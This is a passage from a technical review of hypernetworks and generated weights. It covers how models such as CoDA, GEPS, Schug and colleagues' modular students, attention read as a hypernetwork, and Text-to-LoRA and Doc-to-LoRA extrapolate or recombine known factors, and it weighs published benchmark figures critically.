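Most of this table measures interpolation. The better test of extrapolation is a grid of 2,601 predator-prey systems with β and δ between 0.25 and 1.25, about three quarters of which lie outside the training square. When CoDA adapted to each system, its error was very low inside the square, stayed low in the surrounding area and rose further out. Training had included all nine combinations of the three values for β and δ, so the growing error reflects distance from the training square more than unfamiliar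 combinations.

### Why the fitted code works nearby and fails further out

The success near the square follows from the predator-prey equations, in which raising β by 0.25 adds −0.25xy to the prey's growth rate, whatever β was before. If a step along one column of W adds −xy to the network's output, a longer step in the same direction gives the correct change for a larger β. However, a neural network's output changes in proportion to a change in its weights only when that change is small. Kirchmeyer and colleagues' proof that the codes identify the physical parameters of non-linear systems also holds only for small codes.

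A nearly linear map related the codes to β and δ, and the researchers used it to estimate the parameters of new systems. The average error in these parameter estimates was 0.15% inside the training square and 0.73% outside it. Such a map could also be used in reverse to find the code for a system from its known parameters, without a trajectory.

More data from the new system hardly helps CoDA. On the predator-prey test, its error (×10⁻⁵) was 1.24 with one trajectory, 1.21 with five and 1.20 with ten, while MAML's fell from 3,150 to 173 in the same units. CoDA adapts only two numbers to the new system, and one trajectory is enough to determine them. Any remaining error comes from θ₀ and W, which stay fixed during adaptation.

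A small example shows how this error grows. Suppose that a target network needs the two weights c and c², and that the hypernetwork has a one-number code and is exact at c = 1 and c = 2. All the weights it can generate lie on the straight line through (1, 1) and (2, 4). The distance from the ideal weights to the nearest point on that line is

|(c − 1)(c − 2)| / √10

which is 0.08 at c = 1.5, 0.63 at c = 3 and 1.90 at c = 4. A perfectly fitted code cannot reduce it. To get closer, the designer has to let adaptation change W or θ₀ as well, which means fitting many more numbers and usually collecting more data.

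The length of the code z matters for the same reason. CoDA did best when z had as many numbers as there were varying physical parameters. A shorter code could not represent all the variation, and a longer one did slightly worse.

### Successors to CoDA

CoDA's matrix W has one column as long as the whole target network for each number in the code. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, reduced this cost with a low-rank change in each layer,

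W(z) = W₀ + A · diag(z) · B

where diag(z) is a matrix with the code on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number in the code scales one fixed matrix of rank 1. For a 64 × 64 layer and a two-number code, CoDA needs 8,192 numbers to describe the possible changes and GEPS needs 256. GEPS is still a linear hypernetwork, but with a more restricted set of directions.

Given a single trajectory from a new system, GEPS adapted much better than fine-tuned networks without a code. On the Gray-Scott model, with three past states as input, its relative error was 0.058, compared with 0.351 for a fine-tuned convolutional network. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, the errors were 0.016 and 0.444. The paper calls these tests out-of-distribution because the systems were absent from training, but the systems' parameters may still be within the training range.

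Later results for GEPS are weaker. *PDE-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model that works on a learned representation of the system, compares many methods on parameter extrapolation. On a two-dimensional wave equation, GEPS had a relative error of 1.005, about the same as forecasting zero everywhere, while the new model had an error of 0.157. On a benchmark that combines several equations, the errors were 0.570 for GEPS, 0.038 for the best earlier method and 0.008 for the new model. GEPS did better than most of the other methods on a fluid benchmark, with an error of 0.421 against 0.288 for the new model. Fitting a low-rank code evidently doesn't make extrapolation reliable across different kinds of equation.

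*Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin, 2024) keeps the fitted code but drops the hypernetwork. Its model processes the state and the code separately, then passes the joined results to one shared network. During training, it predicts each system partly from other systems' codes, using a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another. The expansion is accurate only if the network's output varies smoothly with the code, so training encourages this smoothness.

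Nzoyem and colleagues' model had lower errors than CoDA in five of six comparisons on new systems, which included both interpolated and extrapolated parameter values. The difference was large on the Sel'kov model, which can settle into a steady state or one of two cycles, with an error of 0.0020 against 0.0083 for CoDA. Nzoyem and colleagues conclude that a linear hypernetwork is too limited for strongly non-linear systems. However, they measured higher errors for CoDA than Kirchmeyer and colleagues had published, such as 0.0071 against 0.00097 for the fluid flow. If the published figures are used instead, CoDA has the lower error on all four systems that the two papers share. The data and settings may differ between the papers, so this comparison doesn't establish which method is better, but it weakens the case against hypernetworks.

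*Transfer Meta-Learning for State Space Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a linear map from the code to the weights but uses an encoder to compute the code from a recorded trajectory, which avoids optimising it for each new system. Training encourages the two halves of a trajectory to produce similar codes, so that the code describes the system rather than a particular stretch of data. However, the encoder also has to extrapolate. It may never have learned to produce an unusual code that optimisation could find if that code reduced the error.

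*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) studies training data without labels showing which trajectories come from the same system, which CoDA needs.

A model can also use data from a new context without a code or generated weights. The world model in *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a network that predicts the next image from the current one and an action, reads example transitions as part of its input while its weights stay frozen. In a task with a moving point mass, it had to pick the correct next image under two unseen strengths of the applied force. Its accuracy rose from 11.7% without examples to 32.9% with 256, which still leaves about two thirds of the answers wrong. A hypernetwork that receives the same transitions should have to beat this kind of baseline.

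### New robot bodies

A robot's body can differ from those seen in training in its dimensions or its structure. A longer torso is a new value of a familiar variable, so the earlier points about extrapolation apply. An extra pair of legs changes the number of joints and therefore the size of the controller. If each joint supplies two sensor readings, the controller's first weight matrix needs 16 columns for a robot with 8 joints and 24 for a robot with 12. A hypernetwork with a fixed number of outputs cannot produce both matrices without padding or some other workaround.

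One solution is to run the same generator once for each joint, with that joint's description as the context, and have another part of the controller combine the results. The generator can then handle any number of joints. If a new robot's joints resemble those in training, the generator mostly has to interpolate, but the joints still work together in a new way. The part that combines the results has to account for this, so the robot may fail to walk even if the weights for each joint are correct.

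In the embodiment-scaling study described earlier, the held-out robots had the same numbers of legs as the training robots, so good results are evidence of generalisation to new variations of familiar body plans. They don't show how a controller trained on robots with two and four legs would perform on a robot with six. OmniAct's test on a robot at the edge of the training distribution comes closer to extrapolation, but one robot is too few to show how performance changes with distance from the training data.

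Fitting a code can also be harder for robots than for recorded physical systems. CoDA can fit its code to an observed trajectory before forecasting, but a robot has to move to collect data about its own body. If the initial controller makes it fall immediately, the data may contain little information about how it should walk.

### Separating distance from new combinations

*Adapting to Unseen Environments through Explicit Representation of Context* (Tutum and Miikkulainen, 2020) presents an unusually demanding test of extrapolation. The test doesn't involve a hypernetwork but would suit one. An agent flies a ball through gaps between pipes in a version of the game Flappy Bird. Four physical parameters can vary: upward flap strength, forward flap strength, gravity and drag. In training, each parameter varied by up to 20% from its normal value while the other three stayed fixed. In testing,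 all four varied at once by up to 75%, in 10,000 combinations with three episodes each.

The agent cannot observe the physics parameters. One network reacts to the current situation, a second uses memory to collect evidence about the physics, and a third combines their outputs to choose the action. An evolutionary algorithm chose the networks' weights. The complete system passed more pipes and had fewer collisions than versions missing either of the first two networks. A purely reactive network with as many parameters as the complete system generalised worse than a smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

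In this test, the parameters leave their training range and also occur in new combinations. All four parameters are within 20% of normal in only about 0.5% of the test range, so the average result gives almost no information about combinations of familiar values. Two further tests would separate the effects. Varying one parameter at a time by up to 75% would measure extrapolation alone, and varying all four together by up to 20% would measure recombination alone. A model that passes both can still fail the combined test, for example if strong gravity matters much more when the upward flap is weak.

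## New combinations of known factors

In the friction and gravity example of Kirk and colleagues, both factors vary in training, but at least one of them is always 1. Suppose the ideal value of some weight is friction times gravity. The formula friction + gravity − 1 gives the same weight in every training context, because when one factor is 1, both formulas equal the other factor. But when friction and gravity are both 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the other formula gives 0. Each value lies within its training range, but the training data don't determine how the two factors combine.

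A designer can determine how two factors combine by training on contexts in which both vary, or by building in an assumption about their combined effect. The simplest assumption is that each factor adds its own contribution to the weights. The main theory of recombination in hypernetworks is based on this assumption and specifies which combinations the training set must include.

### Weights as sums of modules

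Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied a teacher and a student. The teacher is a fixed network that produces the correct outputs, and the student is a network that learns to match them. The teacher is a linear hypernetwork with M modules, each of which is a weight matrix Θ. For a task with coefficients z, it generates the matrix

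W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Most of the coefficients are zero, so each task mixes only a few modules. The target network multiplies its input x by W(z), applies a ReLU to each hidden neuron, and adds up the results using output weights that all tasks share.

The student has the same design but must learn its own modules and output weights. It receives inputs and correct outputs for each task, but not z or the list of modules involved. For each training task, gradient descent fits a code to the examples and then updates the student's modules. For a new task, the modules stay fixed and the student fits only a new code.

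Like CoDA, the method is few-shot, because the student needs examples of a new task to find the code for its weights. Success on a new combination shows that the student's modules can produce the right weights.

The assumption that weights add up rules out some kinds of combination. Applying two linear steps in sequence means multiplying their matrices, and the product is usually not a weighted sum of the two. This may be one reason the hypernetwork of Fehr and Torr solved almost none of the ARC-1D puzzles that apply two known transformations in sequence. Adding together language-model adapters for different tasks relies on the same assumption.

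### The theorem and its conditions

Schug and colleagues prove that a student with zero error on the training tasks can also reach zero error on every other mixture of the modules, including mixtures of all M at once. The proof requires three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task. Schug and colleagues call this compositional support.
- The groups of modules that appear together form a connected chain through shared members. They call this connected support.
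- The student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

Several technical assumptions are also needed. Each training task must supply unlimited data covering the whole input space, and the input must have at least as many entries as there are modules. The proportions in which a group's modules mix must vary continuously, rather than being fixed at, say, one to one. The teacher must also be non-degenerate, which means that no two neurons in a module have weights along the same line, every output weight is nonzero, and the modules' overall effects are linearly independent.

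Under these conditions, the student's modules are weighted sums of the teacher's modules, apart from reordered neurons and changes of scale or sign. A single student module may combine half of one teacher module with half of another, but this does no harm because a suitable code can undo the mixing.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches zero error. Schug and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot guarantee this for gradient-based training.

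### Six modules and five pairs

Suppose the teacher has six modules, and training includes mixtures of modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Every module appears in training, but a student that fits these mixtures perfectly can still fail on a mixture of modules 1 and 6. This happens because a network's hidden neurons can be reordered without changing its output, the same weight symmetry that makes averaging copied networks work badly.

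A smaller teacher, with two modules, two hidden neurons and four inputs, is enough to show this. The neurons in module 1 respond to x₁ and x₃, and those in module 2 respond to x₂ and x₄. With both output weights equal to 1, the teacher computes

module 1 alone: ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃)

module 2 alone: ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₄)

both modules: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄)

Suppose the student trains only on single modules and stores the neurons of module 2 in the opposite order. Both single-module functions are still exactly right. For a mixture with codes p and q, the student computes

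ReLU(px₁ + qx₄) + ReLU(px₃ + qx₂)

The student matches the teacher when x₁ is 1 and the other inputs are zero only if p is 1. The same test with x₂ shows that q must also be 1. But with both set to 1, the student outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, while the teacher outputs 0, so no code makes the student correct. A training task that mixes the two modules would have exposed the error.

In the six-module case, the pairs 12 and 23 force modules 1, 2 and 3 to use the same neuron order, and the pairs 45 and 56 do the same for modules 4, 5 and 6. Nothing forces the two groups to share an order. With ten hidden neurons, one group can be ordered relative to the other in 3,628,800 ways, and generally only one of them works for the pair 16.

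Adding the pair of modules 3 and 4 connects the two groups. Training on five of the 15 possible pairs is then enough for the hypernetwork to generalise to the other ten, and to every larger combination of the six modules. A chain like this needs only M − 1 pairs for M modules, so 20 modules need 19 of their 190 pairs.

The theorem requires several mixtures of each of the five pairs. If each pair always came in equal proportions, there would be only five weight matrices to learn, and a student with six modules could store each matrix in a separate module without learning what they have in common. Three randomly chosen mixtures per pair are almost certain to be enough. That makes 15 training tasks for the six modules, and the theorem still assumes unlimited data for each task.

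### Students larger than the teacher

A student with spare neurons can fit connected training tasks perfectly in a way that doesn't extend to new ones. Schug and colleagues give an example in which the teacher has three modules and a single hidden neuron, and training covers the pairs 12 and 23. In a simple version, each module responds to one input, so the teacher computes ReLU(z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + z₃x₃). A student with three neurons can compute

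ReLU(z₁x₁ + z₂x₂) + ReLU(z₂x₂ + z₃x₃) − ReLU(z₂x₂)

The answer is correct when z₃ is zero, because the last two terms cancel, and when z₁ is zero, because the first and last terms cancel. For an equal mixture of modules 1 and 3, the student computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃) instead of ReLU(x₁ + x₃). If x₁ is 1 and x₃ is −1, it outputs 1 instead of 0. As before, a different code doesn't fix this error.

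Such solutions exist, but training doesn't always find them. When the mixing proportions varied continuously, large students easily recovered the teacher's modules. When modules were only switched on or off, recovery became noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times as many neurons as the teacher or more than twice as many modules. Changing the strength of weight decay didn't fix this. Slightly oversized students did better than students of exactly the right size because they were easier to train.

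Designers usually don't know how many modules a real set of tasks contains, so they may give the student too few to represent all the tasks, or so many that it memorises them.

### Recombination from limited data

Schug and colleagues then dropped the assumption of unlimited data. In their hyperteacher experiment, the teacher generates several layers of a target network, and each task sums between one and K modules. The student usually has 256 examples per task, and training leaves out about a quarter of the possible combinations of modules.

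They compared a linear and a non-linear hypernetwork with MAML and with ANIL, which shares its features across tasks and fits only the last layer to each task. The table shows percentage accuracy with eight modules, after training on tasks that combined at most two of them.

| Tasks | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Non-linear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training combinations | 60.0 | 61.3 | 89.9 | 96.9 |
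| Held-out combinations | 59.8 | 60.6 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Test tasks with four modules | 59.8 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| Test tasks with eight modules | 58.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 33.1 |

Both hypernetworks performed almost as well on the held-out combinations as on the training combinations. Schug and colleagues conclude that ANIL and MAML fail to recombine, but these two methods scored only about 60% even on the training combinations, so their problem in this experiment was learning the tasks at all. The comparison also favours hypernetworks because a hypernetwork generated the tasks.

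The last two rows are a problem for the theory's practical use. According to the theorem, a student that is perfect on pairs can handle all eight modules together, but these students were only nearly perfect. The non-linear hypernetwork was the best model on familiar numbers of modules and by far the worst on tasks with eight. More gradient steps to fit the code seemed to help somewhat, which suggests that part of the difficulty is in finding the code rather than in the modules. Training on larger combinations, with up to four modules per task, helped more. The linear hypernetwork then scored 88.2% on tasks with eight, and the non-linear one 84.4%.

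Generalisation also depends on the total number of modules. With four modules instead of eight, and again at most two per task, the non-linear hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.1% on training combinations to 90.9% on held-out ones. The linear hypernetwork's fell from 88.3% to 76.4%, although its results varied widely between runs. Four modules allow only ten combinations of one or two, while eight allow 36, so holding out a quarter leaves far fewer examples of how modules combine. But the number of training tasks needed to reach 90% accuracy on held-out combinations rose steeply with the number of modules, and Schug and colleagues describe this scaling as unfavourable.

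They also trained hypernetworks on tasks that each used only one module, so no module was connected to any other. With eight modules, the hypernetworks scored 88% and 96% in training but only 27% on held-out tasks, a drop the paper attributes to disconnection. However, accuracy was just as low on held-out tasks that used a single module. Those tasks would have been training tasks if every module had appeared in training, so some modules were probably missing. That would explain the failure even if neuron order played no part.

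### Preferences and goals

The evidence on disconnection is clearer in a second environment, a grid world in which an agent collects coloured objects. Each task sums at most three of eight preference modules to set the reward for each colour. The model infers the agent's preferences from its optimal behaviour and predicts the value of each action in a new arrangement of objects.

Although preferences add together here, the correct weights for a combination need not be the sum of the weights for each preference. Liking both red and blue objects can make a different route best, so the value of an action under two preferences isn't just the sum of its values under each. Both hypernetworks still predicted the values for new combinations more accurately than ANIL and MAML. Their errors rose when Schug and colleagues split the preferences into clusters that never appeared together in training,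 although the number of training combinations stayed about the same. Errors also rose when one preference was missing from training.

In a third environment, a goal combines a maze, a target object, an action to perform on it and the quadrant containing the object. The hypernetworks again predicted the optimal actions for new goals better than ANIL and MAML. Removing one quadrant from training hurt the hypernetworks more than the other two methods, which suggests that the hypernetworks' advantage came from learning the separate parts of a goal.

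Oversized students caused no clear harm in either environment. The warning about size may apply mainly to tasks that switch modules on and off, or only to models larger than those tested, since computer memory limited the range of sizes.

### Attention as a generator of weights

Part of a transformer works like a hypernetwork. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows this by rearranging the equation for multi-head attention, the operation that lets each token (a word or other item in a sequence) draw on the others.

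Each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens. The usual interpretation of a score is how strongly one token draws on another. The head also has two matrices, which transform the other token's vector before adding it to the result. Write Θₕ for the product of these two matrices in head h, and aₕ for its score for a particular pair of tokens. With H heads, the other token's vector x then contributes

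(a₁Θ₁ + a₂Θ₂ + … + a_HΘ_H) x

The bracket has the same form as W(z). The matrices Θ act as modules, and the scores across the heads act as a code that selects the operation applied to x. If one head's matrix copies x and another's reverses its sign, scores of 0.6 and 0.1 contribute 0.5x, and swapping the scores contributes −0.5x. All pairs of tokens share the same modules, so training favours reusable ones.

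The rearrangement is exact, but it doesn't prove that trained transformers use their heads in this way. If attention recombines operations, making each operation more powerful should improve recombination. Schug and colleagues therefore built HYLA, a variant that adds a ReLU between the two matrices of the generated operation and normalises the scores across heads instead of across tokens, without adding parameters.

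One test used fuzzy logic, in which variables lie between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. Each task joined several terms with "or", and each term joined all the variables, some of them negated, with "and". The model received examples of a task in its input and had to predict the output for a new case. With enough examples, HYLA and two standard forms of attention could all solve combinations of terms absent from training. As the share of held-out combinations grew, HYLA's accuracy fell less than the others'. An ablation showed that the improvement needed both the ReLU and the new normalisation.

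No model could handle functions made of terms that never appeared in training. These terms used the same variables and the same three operations as the familiar ones, so the models had apparently learned whole terms rather than the operations inside them. A function that its designer considers a new combination of known operations may therefore contain parts that the model never learned.

The harder test, SRAVEN, is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of figures. Each panel in SRAVEN contains four whole numbers from 0 to 7, and each number follows one of eight rules along its row, such as addition or a steady progression. The order of the numbers changes from column to column, so the model has to work out which ones belong together. An answer is correct only if all four numbers in the last panel are right.

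A quarter of the rule combinations were absent from training. With enough data and large enough models, all three kinds of attention solved about 80% of the problems built from these combinations. HYLA did better than the others when the models were small or had fewer training problems, which numbered between 25 and 40 million.

A simple classifier trained on attention scores from familiar tasks could identify the rule in use on unseen rule combinations, particularly from the later layers. This is good evidence that the same patterns of scores recur in new combinations, although it doesn't show how much of the computation depends on them. In HYLA, addition and subtraction had very similar attention scores.

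Accuracy on new combinations also dropped noticeably when the models had only one head. A single head can rescale its one module but has no other module to combine it with. It also has only one attention pattern per token, so it cannot draw on different tokens in different ways. Either limitation could explain the drop.

In a language-modelling experiment with 50 million parameters and 130 billion tokens, HYLA outperformed ordinary linear attention and came close to standard softmax attention. The experiment measured overall prediction, so it provides no direct evidence about recombination.

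### Recombination without a hypernetwork

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested whether networks can recombine known factors without modular weights. They used ordinary ReLU networks that receive the data and a description of the task concatenated into one input. A hyperteacher generated the tasks by summing K of M weight matrices, with coefficients between 0.5 and 1.

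Performance on held-out combinations improved with more training tasks and, given enough tasks, with larger networks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, a large network that received the true coefficients reached an R² (the share of variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain) of 1.00 on held-out combinations. It did equally well with a rotated version of the coefficients or a sentence naming the modules. R² was 0.95 or 0.98 when Redhardt and colleagues scrambled the coefficients in non-linear ways, and 0.97 when the network received only examples of the task.

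The networks that recombined well had usually recovered the coefficients internally. A linear decoder could not predict the coefficients at all from the raw examples, but it predicted them with an R² of 0.90 from the activations in the third layer. Networks that failed to recombine could lose this information in their deeper layers even when they had received the coefficients directly, so a clean description of the context is not enough for recombination.

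Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an ordinary network can imitate the hyperteacher without storing each combination separately. For a maximum error of ε, the number of neurons it needs grows in proportion to

1/√ε + M

when the sizes of the teacher's layers are fixed. With three modules per task, going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of possible groups from 560 to 4,960, but only doubles the second term.

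The construction in the proof resembles a hypernetwork. The network's first layer computes the weighted sum of modules, so the generated weights appear as activations rather than as the weights of a second network. Later layers use ReLU units to approximate the products of these weights and the data. As with the reversed motor, the approximation holds only over a bounded range of inputs. The proof does not guarantee that gradient descent finds such a solution.

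These results weaken the claim that recombination requires a modular design. A modular design may still have advantages, because Redhardt and colleagues compared ordinary networks with transformers, not with hypernetworks trained on the same tasks. Architecture did affect efficiency, since transformers needed less data than ordinary networks. Concatenation may be enough when there are plenty of varied tasks, but when there are few, assuming that weights add up could save a lot of data if the assumption is correct.

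The two studies' results on model size also seem to conflict. Larger models did better in Redhardt and colleagues' work, but greater size sometimes harmed the student networks in the earlier study. A likely reason is that the earlier students could use any code for each training task, which makes it easy to reserve a module for a single task. A network that receives a fixed description of the task can't adjust its code in this way.

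### Which combinations the training set needs

Ordinary networks also need connected training tasks. In the example with four inputs, the teacher and the student with the swapped neurons would produce identical single-module training data, so no learner, whatever its architecture or size, can tell from that data which of the two is correct. In the experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, both disconnected groups and missing modules impaired recombination.

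Performance also dropped noticeably when a few modules appeared rarely in the training data, probably because a network can memorise a handful of tasks instead of learning the module they share. Having a few modules that appeared especially often did no harm. A training set should therefore include each factor in many different combinations, even if some factors are more common than others.

Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion for image models. In controlled experiments, the models learned to recombine concepts when the training data included a greater variety of concepts and combinations, but not when it was only larger. Variety moved the models towards representations in which each concept adds its own component, and Uselis and colleagues prove that such representations allow perfect generalisation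 from few combinations. DINO and CLIP, two widely used pretrained models, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a simulated robot to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, using a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not trained on. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it did equally well on the training commands but succeeded on only 29% of the others. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the number of training commands from about 60 to 16, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the number of training examples.

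## Language-model adapters generated from task descriptions, documents and code

A large language model has many abilities before a hypernetwork changes anything. In most recent work, the hypernetwork leaves the model's billions of weights frozen and generates only a LoRA, the low-rank weight change described earlier. The context is text, such as a task description, a document or a code repository.

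A hypernetwork's good results on new tasks are weak evidence that it will do well on new documents. If the task description is "choose the sentence that contradicts common sense", the base model may already have the necessary knowledge, and the adapter only has to make the model use it. If the context is the minutes of yesterday's meeting, the base model has no information about what the participants decided, so the generated weights have to supply every fact in the answer.

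### From text to LoRA matrices

The adapter adds a product BA to a weight matrix, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The rank r is usually between 4 and 16. The main designs differ in how they summarise the text and how they turn the summary into A and B.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, compress a task description into a single vector with a pretrained text encoder. A small network takes this vector, along with labels for a layer and a type of weight matrix, and outputs the LoRA matrices A and B for that position. Most of the network's parameters are in its output layer, so they built three sizes. The largest, with 55 million parameters, outputs both matrices at once, and the smallest, with 5 million, outputs one rank at a time. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had earlier tried generating adapters from very short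 descriptions, such as "when does" for the task of answering questions that contain those words.

A single vector can identify a task but can hold little of a document's contents. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the document through the frozen base model and records the activations at every layer. To adapt one layer, r learned query vectors attend to the activations that enter it. Each result becomes one row of the LoRA matrix A and one column of B.

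Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, generates an adapter for each, and stacks the matrices. For two chunks, this gives

[B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where the semicolon means that A₁ stands on top of A₂. Stacking is therefore the same as adding the two weight changes. The rank grows with the length of the document, while the hypernetwork's output for each chunk stays the same size.

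Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, do without a large output layer. They append learned memory tokens to the text and run both through the base model, with a small extra adapter trained for this step. The states of the memory tokens at all layers form a grid. A lightweight transformer mixes information alternately across layers and across tokens, and the software then reshapes the numbers in the grid into A and B. The grid must contain at least as many numbers as the adapter, which requires

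M = ⌈rD/H⌉

memory tokens, where H is the width of the base model, D is the sum of the input and output sizes of all matrices in one layer, and the brackets mean rounding up. With r = 8, H = 4,096 and D = 65,536, M is 128. Because no small embedding feeds a linear output layer, the generated weights do not have to lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### New tasks

Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA on Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Zhyper* (2025), which follows the same procedure, they set aside 11 tasks for evaluation and removed 10 datasets that could have contaminated the test benchmarks. This left 479 tasks for training, each with 128 descriptions. They tested the hypernetwork on ten benchmarks outside the training set.

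The table shows average accuracy on eight of the benchmarks, excluding the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The figures come from *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, and the base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Adapter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 71.9% |
| Generated from the task description | 73.9% |
| Trained on data from the benchmark's own task | 75.8% |

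The generated adapters come close to ordinary fine-tuning without using any examples of the new task. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports that they reach about 98% of the performance of task-specific adapters, but the base model alone already reaches 79%. The shared adapter is a more informative baseline. Like domain randomisation, it uses one set of weights for every task, and it accounts for 11.9 of the 13.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains over the base model. Generating a different adapter for each description adds the other 2 points.

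Charakorn and colleagues trained some versions to copy existing adapters and others end to end on the tasks. On the ten unseen benchmarks, the end-to-end versions averaged 66.3% and the copying versions 61.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to end-to-end training grouping similar tasks more effectively. This fits the earlier discussion of weight symmetry, since adapters from separate training runs can have very different weights even if their tasks are similar.

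After training on nine benchmark-specific adapters, Text-to-LoRA reproduced them closely enough to match their performance on the same benchmarks. According to Sakana AI's own summary, *Text-to-LoRA*, compressing hundreds of adapters this way is lossy but preserves task performance. These results show that the hypernetwork can store adapters, but not that it can generate good ones for new tasks.

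Text-to-LoRA scored higher on unseen tasks when it was trained on more tasks. Its scores also depended on how closely a new task resembled the training tasks, and it performed worse than task-specific adapters on complex tasks that were very different from those it was trained on.

Descriptions that didn't match the task lowered the scores, so the hypernetwork does use its context. In one example from The Decoder, a precise description led to the right answer to a word problem about sheep, while a generic one led to a wrong answer. However, SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI* reports that the end-to-end version can generate reasonable adapters even from random descriptions. The comparison with the shared adapter would suggest the same, because if most of the improvement is common to all tasks, a bad description loses only the part specific to one task.

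### What an update for a new task changes

In *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, Cohen and Shapira (2026) trained a hypernetwork, which they call a meta-model, to generate weight changes for Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. During training, they used thousands of tasks, each with an adapter found by gradient descent, and also ran the base model with the generated changes applied. They suggest that a paragraph of text can improve the model so much because the meta-model learns to correct tendencies of the base model that interfere with a task, such as favouring one answer option or writing too much.

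In an experiment by Takehi and colleagues, a stronger model edited 0.016% of the weights of a related small model. The small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that reached the length limit without a final answer fell from 93% to 33%. The edit had stopped the model from repeating itself but hadn't taught it any mathematics.

Cohen and Shapira tested their meta-model on 75 public benchmarks. They wrote a one-paragraph description of each task, then compared using it to generate a weight change with placing it in the base model's prompt. The weight change scored higher on 59 benchmarks and lower on 8, and the two scores were within a few points of each other on the other 8. On 44 of the 59, the gain was unlikely to be due to chance.

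The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the benchmarks. The third column shows results for the base model with as many training examples as fit in its prompt, between 47 and 84. The last column shows results when the weight change is generated from 100 examples instead of a description.

| Benchmark | Description in prompt | Weights from description | Examples in prompt | Weights from examples |
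|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 71.5 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.9 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.3 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.5 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| ComVE | 50.0 | 91.1 | 51.2 | 91.4 |

ComVE tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences contradicts common sense, so the base model's 50.0% is no better than chance. One paragraph cannot contain the common sense needed for 990 test items, so the weight change probably let the base model use knowledge it already had. On the first four benchmarks in the table, examples in the prompt did about as well as the generated weights, so part of the method's overall lead comes from comparing it with a description alone.

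The losses fit the same explanation. Two of the eight were on NQ-open and WebQuestions, which require the model to recall facts that the task description doesn't contain. The score improved on DROP, where the question includes the passage with the answer.

Cohen and Shapira also compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning. When both used the same 16 labelled examples, the generated weights beat a trained LoRA on 24 benchmarks and lost on 14. Sixteen examples are few for fine-tuning, so the comparison favours a method already trained on thousands of other tasks.

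Some of the 75 benchmarks came from datasets that Cohen and Shapira had also used to build the meta-model's training tasks. They removed test items that also occurred in the training data, so these benchmarks measure performance on new questions from a familiar source.

### New documents

Doc-to-LoRA learns by context distillation. A teacher, which is the base model with the document c in its prompt, answers a question x. The student is the same model with the generated adapter and no document. Training changes the hypernetwork so that the student's answers become more like the teacher's:

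minimise the average of KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x) )

Here p is the base model, p_c is the base model with the adapter for c, and KL measures how much the student's probabilities for each answer y differ from the teacher's. Ordinary context distillation trains a separate adapter for every document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a hypernetwork on many documents, then runs it once to generate the adapter for a new document.

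Charakorn and colleagues first tested how well the hypernetwork handles longer texts. They hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long text and asked for the number. The training texts had 32 to 256 tokens, split into up to eight chunks. The test texts had many more chunks, each up to 1,024 tokens long.

| Length of the text | Text in the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
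| Up to 8,000 tokens | Perfect | Perfect |
| 8,000 to 40,000 tokens | Sharp drop | Close to perfect |
| Over 40,000 tokens | – | Gradual decline |

The base model, Gemma-2-2B, can handle only 8,000 tokens at once, which explains its drop. Doc-to-LoRA handled up to 40,000 tokens, more than 150 times the length of the longest training text. It also needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer, while the base model needed over 12 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

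This is extrapolation in length, but the amount of information the adapter must store hardly grows. A four-digit number has 10,000 possible values, so it takes about 13 bits to store however long the text is. The chunks without the number only have to produce weight changes that do no harm. The decline beyond 40 chunks may come from many of these small, useless changes adding up.

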